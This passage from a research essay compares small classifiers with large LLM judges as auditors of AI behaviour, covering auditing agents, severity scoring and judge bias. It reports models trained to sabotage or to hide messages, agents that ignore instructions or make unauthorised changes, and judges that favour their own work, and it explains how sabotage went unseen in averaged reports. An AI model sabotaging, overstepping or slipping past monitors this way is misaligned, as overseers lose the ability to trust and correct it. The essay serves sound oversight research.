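| Hides messages in synthetic training data | No | +4 points, no clear effect |

The judge clearly helped the agent on only one behaviour, which the judge had trained on and the agent struggled to find alone. The agent usually identified the model with the secret loyalty without help, and the judge's scores seem to have led it away from the right answer. The judge didn't measurably help on behaviours outside its training data.

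Part of the problem was how the agent used the judge. When free to choose, the agent made 98% of its calls to score the single response it had just obtained, so the judge mostly checked a hypothesis the agent already had. Because Sonnet had also supplied the training labels, the judge's scores were probably rougher versions of ones the agent could have produced itself. A small instrument trained on human labels or logs might add more.

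The judge didn't save money either. It accounted for about 0.01–0.02% of an audit's cost, while the investigating model accounted for at least 97%, so a small judge can save money only by shortening the investigation. When the agent was instructed to use the judge early, investigations took more rounds, which raised the total cost by about 17%.

### Stronger investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator throughout AuditBench, so their results don't show how much a stronger investigator would help. *How good are slop vestigators* compares twelve models as investigators. The models received the logs of a real incident, in which a group of AI agents had used an obscure wiki as a message board, and wrote reports on what had happened. Another model graded the reports mainly on how many of the human investigators' findings they included.

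Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although in most of its longer runs the system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 38.4%. Astra had found more than it reported, and when asked for a longer report it covered 6 percentage points more of the findings. It scored low partly because it was weak at choosing what mattered, which a benchmark of individual verdicts wouldn't reveal.

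Giving a model more time or more runs can help as much as using a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with a ten-minute limit and 48.6% with a two-hour limit, a larger difference than the one between Sol and Astra. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved an auditing exercise 13% of the time, and pooling findings from many runs raised this to 42%.

Summarising results across transcripts can also hide evidence of sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across roughly 700 scenarios, along with scores and a summary report for each model. The reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor found the other two by reading the transcripts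 with the most worrying scores.

The large judge almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries for individual transcripts. The sabotage was obscured when the system averaged thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other minor misbehaviour, much as the simple Gemini read-out missed an attack among the harmless tokens of a long prompt. Sorting the transcripts by score, which takes only a short script, was more useful here than the automated report.

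### How consistently models score severity

Auditors also have to decide which of their findings are serious. In July 2026, Apollo Research tested 16 prompted models on this task, using 2,904 sessions from coding agents. It had inserted failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions into real sessions. Each model used a rubric to score each failure's severity from 1 to 10.

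Larger and newer models did better on average and gave more similar scores when they assessed the same session again. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. With extended reasoning turned off, it reached 0.89, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.69 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72. Turning reasoning on raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09, so extra computation made up for only part of their disadvantage.

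A model can score consistently and still be wrong. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 because it identified the violation and then discounted it on the grounds that nothing had gone wrong. In another session, an agent committed a token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.5 again gave 7. An auditor who sends everything above a fixed score for human review would get very different results from these two models.

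Models also produced the reference scores, using a longer process in which they were given information about the inserted failure. Apollo Research's staff agreed with the result in 99 of the 100 cases they checked, but large judges may still have scored better because they resemble the models that produced the reference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any model agreed with the reference, so part of their agreement comes from shared habits.

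All 16 judges were prompted general models. The test therefore shows that larger judges score severity more consistently than smaller ones, but not whether they do so more consistently than a trained classifier. Most of the judges did worst on ignored instructions, the failure most similar to an agent promising to open files one at a time and then reading them in a batch.

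## What a decisive comparison would require

The auditor and the frontier judge differed in size, training, output format and the question they answered, so a win for either could come from any of these differences. Most other comparisons have the same problem. A decisive experiment would vary one of these factors at a time and score the results against labels that no language model had produced.

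### Separating size from training

Suppose researchers give a small and a large model the same task, first with only a prompt and then after training both on the same labelled examples. The accuracies below are hypothetical.

| | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 80% |
| Large model | 75% | 88% |

The large model is better when both models get the same treatment, by 15 points with a prompt and by 8 after training. Most studies test only the trained small model and the prompted large one, and here the small model would win that comparison by 5 points because only it was trained.

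Filling in the whole table requires one family of open-weight models at several sizes, such as Qwen3, which ranges from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Researchers could use each size in four ways: prompted without examples, prompted with examples, fine-tuned, and frozen with a read-out. Four sizes would give 16 instruments. All the examples would come from the same pool of labelled replies. The weights have to be open because fine-tuning and read-outs require access to the model's internals. Shin calls a read-out of the judge's own activity the natural next control for the auditor, but didn't run it because the judge's internals weren't accessible.

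The comparison should also vary the number of labelled examples, from perhaps 50 to 5,000. Read-outs can learn from fewer than 100 examples per class and fine-tuning usually needs more, so testing with only one amount of data could favour one method. Even using models from one family isn't a perfect control, because developers often train their smaller models on the output of larger ones.

The experiment also needs trivial baselines, such as a regression on word counts and a rule that always gives the most common answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with three prompted judges on human-labelled benchmarks. On one benchmark of chatbot replies, giving the same rating every time was right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three judges.

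### Targets, formats and unfamiliar material

Researchers should score each instrument on both exposure and manifestation, using a separate version of each trained instrument and a separate question for each prompted one. All the instruments should return scores, since a threshold can later turn a score into a verdict. Researchers can get a score from a prompted judge by dividing the probability it gives to "yes" by the combined probability it gives to "yes" and "no". Shin obtained the judge's scores this way but changed the question at the same time, so a new experiment should change the scoring method and the question separately.

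The comparison should also run each instrument on every reply with and without the tool-call log. This would give 32 versions of the 16 instruments and show whether a small model with the log beats a large one without it.

Researchers should then test every version on generators and behaviours that were absent from the training data, separately and together. This matters most for fine-tuned judges. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, note that developers often prefer these judges to prompted frontier models because they perform better at smaller sizes, but that standard evaluations leave out several practical concerns, such as future-proofing and generalisation to new questions.

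Three generators are too few for us to be confident that the judge would lead on a new set of models. In Shin's test of manifestation, the auditor trailed the judge's verdicts by 0.02 and 0.09 AUROC on the two GPT-family generators and by 0.25 on Claude Haiku. Shin's 95% interval for the average difference, −0.19 to −0.05, applies to new replies from the same three models. If we treat the three as a sample of all possible generators, the interval widens to about −0.41 to +0.17. Ten generators with the same spread would narrow the margin to about ±0.08.

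### Why the labels can't come from another judge

Suppose a judge and the model that supplies the labels are each right on 85% of yes/no cases, and both are wrong on the same 10% of cases. A small classifier is right on 90%, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The judge matches the labels on 90% of cases, because the mistakes it shares with the labelling model count as correct. The classifier matches them on only 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%, so it scores 12 points lower than the judge even though it is more accurate.

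Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases. A frontier model is therefore an especially poor source of labels for testing a frontier judge.

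Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them, after controlling for accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer didn't prevent this, and revealing it slightly weakened the bias.

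A model might rank its own answer higher because it sees a merit that the others miss. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ruled this out by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge passed work that had actually failed, and divided its rate for its own work by its rate for unrelated models' work. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures. It was also right in 97% of its verdicts, so the ratio is so large partly because it rarely passed anyone else's. The bias doesn't clearly grow with size:

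| Judge | Ratio on code tests | Ratio on simple instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.21 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 |

A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

The layout of the conversation also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate code either in a fresh conversation or in the same response in which they had written it. The AUROC for telling working code from faulty code fell from 0.99 in the fresh conversation to 0.89 in the same response. The effect was weak or absent for code from other sources, so a test on a fixed set of other models' outputs can make a judge look more reliable than it will be when it monitors itself. The models that generate the test outputs should therefore include the judges themselves.

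A classifier that never writes text cannot favour its own writing, but it can inherit a judge's mistakes through its training labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, an open decision model from Perplexity whose training data include labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. They took each decision model's most confident mistakes on seven sets of ratings and checked whether three prompted judges gave the same wrong answer. The judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's mistakes and 86.5% of Decider's, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. Some of these may not be mistakes, since among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

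### Labels that avoid the problem

Secure tool-call logs are the best reference for claims about actions, and a record of earlier conversations can settle whether a chatbot invented a memory.

Planting a behaviour in a model also gives a label known to be correct, but the label applies to the model rather than to each reply. A model trained to invent citations will sometimes cite real papers, so somebody still has to determine whether the behaviour appeared in a given reply.

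Most manifestations without a log therefore need human labels. Labellers should not know which prompt or generator produced a reply, or how any instrument rated it. At least two should read each reply, so that researchers can report scores separately for the replies on which the labellers disagreed. When a claim concerns actions, labellers also need the log, because the majority verdict of Shin's text-only raters missed every compliant session.

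A decisive comparison would need people to label every case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 collections of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. So, as the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

### How many replies to test

Suppose two instruments read the same replies. Let p be the share on which exactly one of them is right, and d the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of replies required is roughly:

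n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

With a 5-point difference and disagreement on 20% of replies, this gives (0.877 + 0.373)² / 0.0025, or about 625 replies. In a typical sample of that size, only the better instrument would be right on 78 replies, and only the other on 47. McNemar's test would give (78 − 47)² / 125 = 7.7, well above the significance threshold of 3.84.

Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 3,900 replies. The number needed also rises when the two instruments disagree more often. On Shin's manifestation labels, exactly one instrument was right on 209 of the 720 replies, or 29%, and at that rate detecting a 5-point difference would take about 900. The judge alone was right on 170 replies and the auditor alone on 39, an actual difference of 18 points. More replies from the same generators would therefore add little, and much less than better labels and more generators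 would.

With 16 instruments there are 120 possible pairs. If no two instruments really differed, testing every pair at a 5% threshold would still produce about six "significant" differences, so researchers should name the few comparisons that matter before they collect any data.

### Turning flags into a rate

A regulator may care less about individual replies than about how often a model misbehaves. Counting flags can give a very wrong estimate of that rate. If the behaviour truly appears in 10% of replies, and the two instruments have the sensitivity and specificity that Shin measured for them on manifestation, the judge would flag 0.10 × 0.716 + 0.90 × 0.004 = 7.5% of replies and the auditor would flag 0.10 × 0.671 + 0.90 × 0.248 = 29%.

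Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is (0.0752 − 0.004) / 0.712 = 10% for the judge and (0.2903 − 0.248) / 0.423 = 10% for the auditor.

The auditor's estimate is much noisier, mainly because its correction divides by a smaller number. If chance raises the share flagged by one percentage point, the corrected rate rises by 1.4 points for the judge and 2.4 for the auditor. The auditor's specificity is also harder to estimate precisely. If we measured it as 0.78 instead of 0.752, the corrected rate would rise from 10% to nearly 16%. The margins below use Lee and colleagues' variance formula.

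| | Judge | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.716 | 0.671 |
| Specificity | 0.996 | 0.752 |
| Share flagged | 7.5% | 29% |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 23% |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |
| 95% margin from 1,000 replies, error rates known exactly | ±2.3 points | ±6.7 points |
| 95% margin from 1,000 replies, error rates estimated from 200 random human labels | ±3.8 points | ±16 points |

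Labelling 200 random replies by hand, without either instrument, would give a margin of ±4.2 points. The judge's margin is barely better, and the corrected auditor's is far worse. Lee and colleagues' result implies that an instrument with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% before its corrected estimate can beat the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

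The correction works even if the behaviour is more common in the labelled sample than in the replies under test, but it assumes that the instrument's error rates are the same in both. Shin's figures imply that the judge caught 6 of the 15 replies from Claude Haiku that showed a trait, and 155 of the 210 from the other two generators, so the error rates may differ. If we used the overall sensitivity of 0.716 on a model where the real figure was 0.4, we would estimate a true rate of 10% as 5.6%. Researchers therefore need labels for some replies from each generator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can allow for error rates that differ between groups of outputs.

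### How many human labels an instrument can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any judge can contribute. They assume that people label a random sample of replies, that the judge scores as many replies as we like, and that we combine the two into an estimate that is right on average. With yes/no labels and verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

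1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, then ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, is provably at most 0.5. Such a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many replies it evaluates.

Suppose a model fails on 10 replies in 100 and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10 in 100. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms, because it then catches all ten failures. In that case, half of its 20 flags are right, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones (ρ²) is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with its verdicts can estimate the failure rate as precisely as 180 human labels alone. If all its mistakes are misses, it flags nothing and adds no information, although it is still right 90% of the time.

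With a true rate of 10% again, the generator behaves well in 90% of replies. Shin's auditor is right on 74% of replies, less often than the generator behaves well, so the limit of two applies. The auditor's actual factor is only 1.08, which means it makes 100 human labels as informative as 108. Shin's judge is right on 97% of replies, so the limit doesn't apply, and its factor is 2.9. This advantage shrinks as models improve. If the behaviour appeared in only 1% of replies, the same judge's factor would be 1.8.

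The theorem covers any cheap source of labels, including small classifiers and careless human raters. Its limit rises gradually from two as the judge improves, reaching four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues also expect exceptions where judging is much easier than the task (a script that counts file reads is an extreme case), or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Advocates of small instruments expect them to do well when such data is available, so the theorem doesn't count against a well-trained small classifier.

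In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes/no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that returned probabilities did somewhat better, which is another reason to collect scores.

### Comparing at equal cost

In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the prompted judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget. Running a decision model again on the same replies would mostly repeat its mistakes, so the savings should go towards scoring more replies or paying for human labels.

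The table below compares four designs on 1,000 replies, 100 of which show a trait. It uses Shin's measured error rates, including those for flagging a reply only when both instruments flag it, and assumes the auditor's running cost is negligible.

| Design | Replies the judge reads | Traits found | False alarms | 95% margin for the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 1,000 | 72 | 4 | ±2.3 points |
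| Judge reads a random sample | 290 | 21 | 1 | ±4.3 points |
| Auditor reads everything, judge reads what it flags | 290 | 51 | about 0 | ±2.7 points |
| Auditor alone | 0 | 67 | 223 | ±6.7 points |

When the auditor chooses which 290 replies the judge reads, the judge finds more than twice as many traits. The estimate of the overall rate is also more precise if we know the error rates. But this design misses about half of the traits and, without correction, would give a rate of 5.1%. To check for misses without relying on old error rates, the judge or a person should also read a random sample of the 710 replies that the auditor didn't flag.

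Using two instruments in sequence improves accuracy only if the second is right where the first is confidently wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending a decision model's less confident verdicts to a prompted judge. This usually more than halved the cost of matching the best prompted judge, but with judges from the vendors' cheaper range it never beat the best single instrument by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the threshold in hindsight. The errors of Shin's two instruments overlap less. Both were wrong on 27 of the 720 replies, whereas independent errors would have produced about 18. But the auditor made three times as many mistakes as the judge, so much of the difference between them comes from the auditor's lower accuracy.

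To estimate a rate, we don't need to know a rater's error rates in advance if a better rater scores a random sample of the same cases. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheap rater to score every case and a more expensive one to score a random share of them. The average difference between their scores on that share is then used to correct the cheap rater's overall result. For example, the auditor might flag 29% of 1,000 replies. In a random sample of 200 of those replies, it also flags 29%, but people find the trait in only 10%. The auditor's rate is 19 points too high in the sample, so we subtract 19 points from its overall rate and get 10%.

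They also derive the best share of cases for the costly rater:

share = √( (cheap cost / costly cost) × E / (V − E) )

E is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and V is the variance of the costly one. For yes/no ratings, E is the share of cases on which the two disagree. At a true rate of 10%, V is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The judge's E is 0.032, so if it costs half a cent per reply and a human label costs a dollar, people should label about 5% of the replies. The auditor's E is 0.256, which is larger than V, so the rule is to ignore its verdicts and have people label as many replies as the budget allows. Converting the auditor's flags into calibrated probabilities would make them usable, but the saving still couldn't exceed the limit of about 8% from Dorner and colleagues' formula.

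The result is only as accurate as the costly rater. If the judge replaced people in that role, the procedure would converge on the judge's figure of 7.5%, not the true 10%. Even so, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, for picking the best items in a list, correcting a cheap judge's bias was more cost-effective than paying for a frontier judge.

### What each result would support

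The full experiment could produce several of these results at once.

| Result | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| Trained small models match trained large ones, even on new generators and behaviours | Small instruments: judging faithfulness takes little capacity |
| Trained large models stay ahead however many labels both receive | Large judges, wherever the extra accuracy is worth the cost |
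| Trained small models beat prompted large ones but lose to large ones given the same examples | Neither side's claim about size: training explains the small models' earlier wins |
| Small models lead on familiar behaviours and large ones on new behaviours | Small instruments for monitoring known failures, large judges for audits |
| Read-outs improve as the host grows, while small separate models stay well behind | Read-outs for developers with access to a large model's internals, but not small standalone auditors |
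| The ranking changes between exposure and manifestation, even in matched formats | No general winner: the choice depends on the target |
| Adding the log removes most of the difference between sizes | Better records before better readers |
| Without the log, no instrument beats the trivial baselines | Shin's stronger claim that text can't reveal this kind of conduct, at least for the agents and readers tested |
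| At equal cost, a small instrument followed by a judge beats either alone | Combined designs, with a random check of what the small instrument passes |
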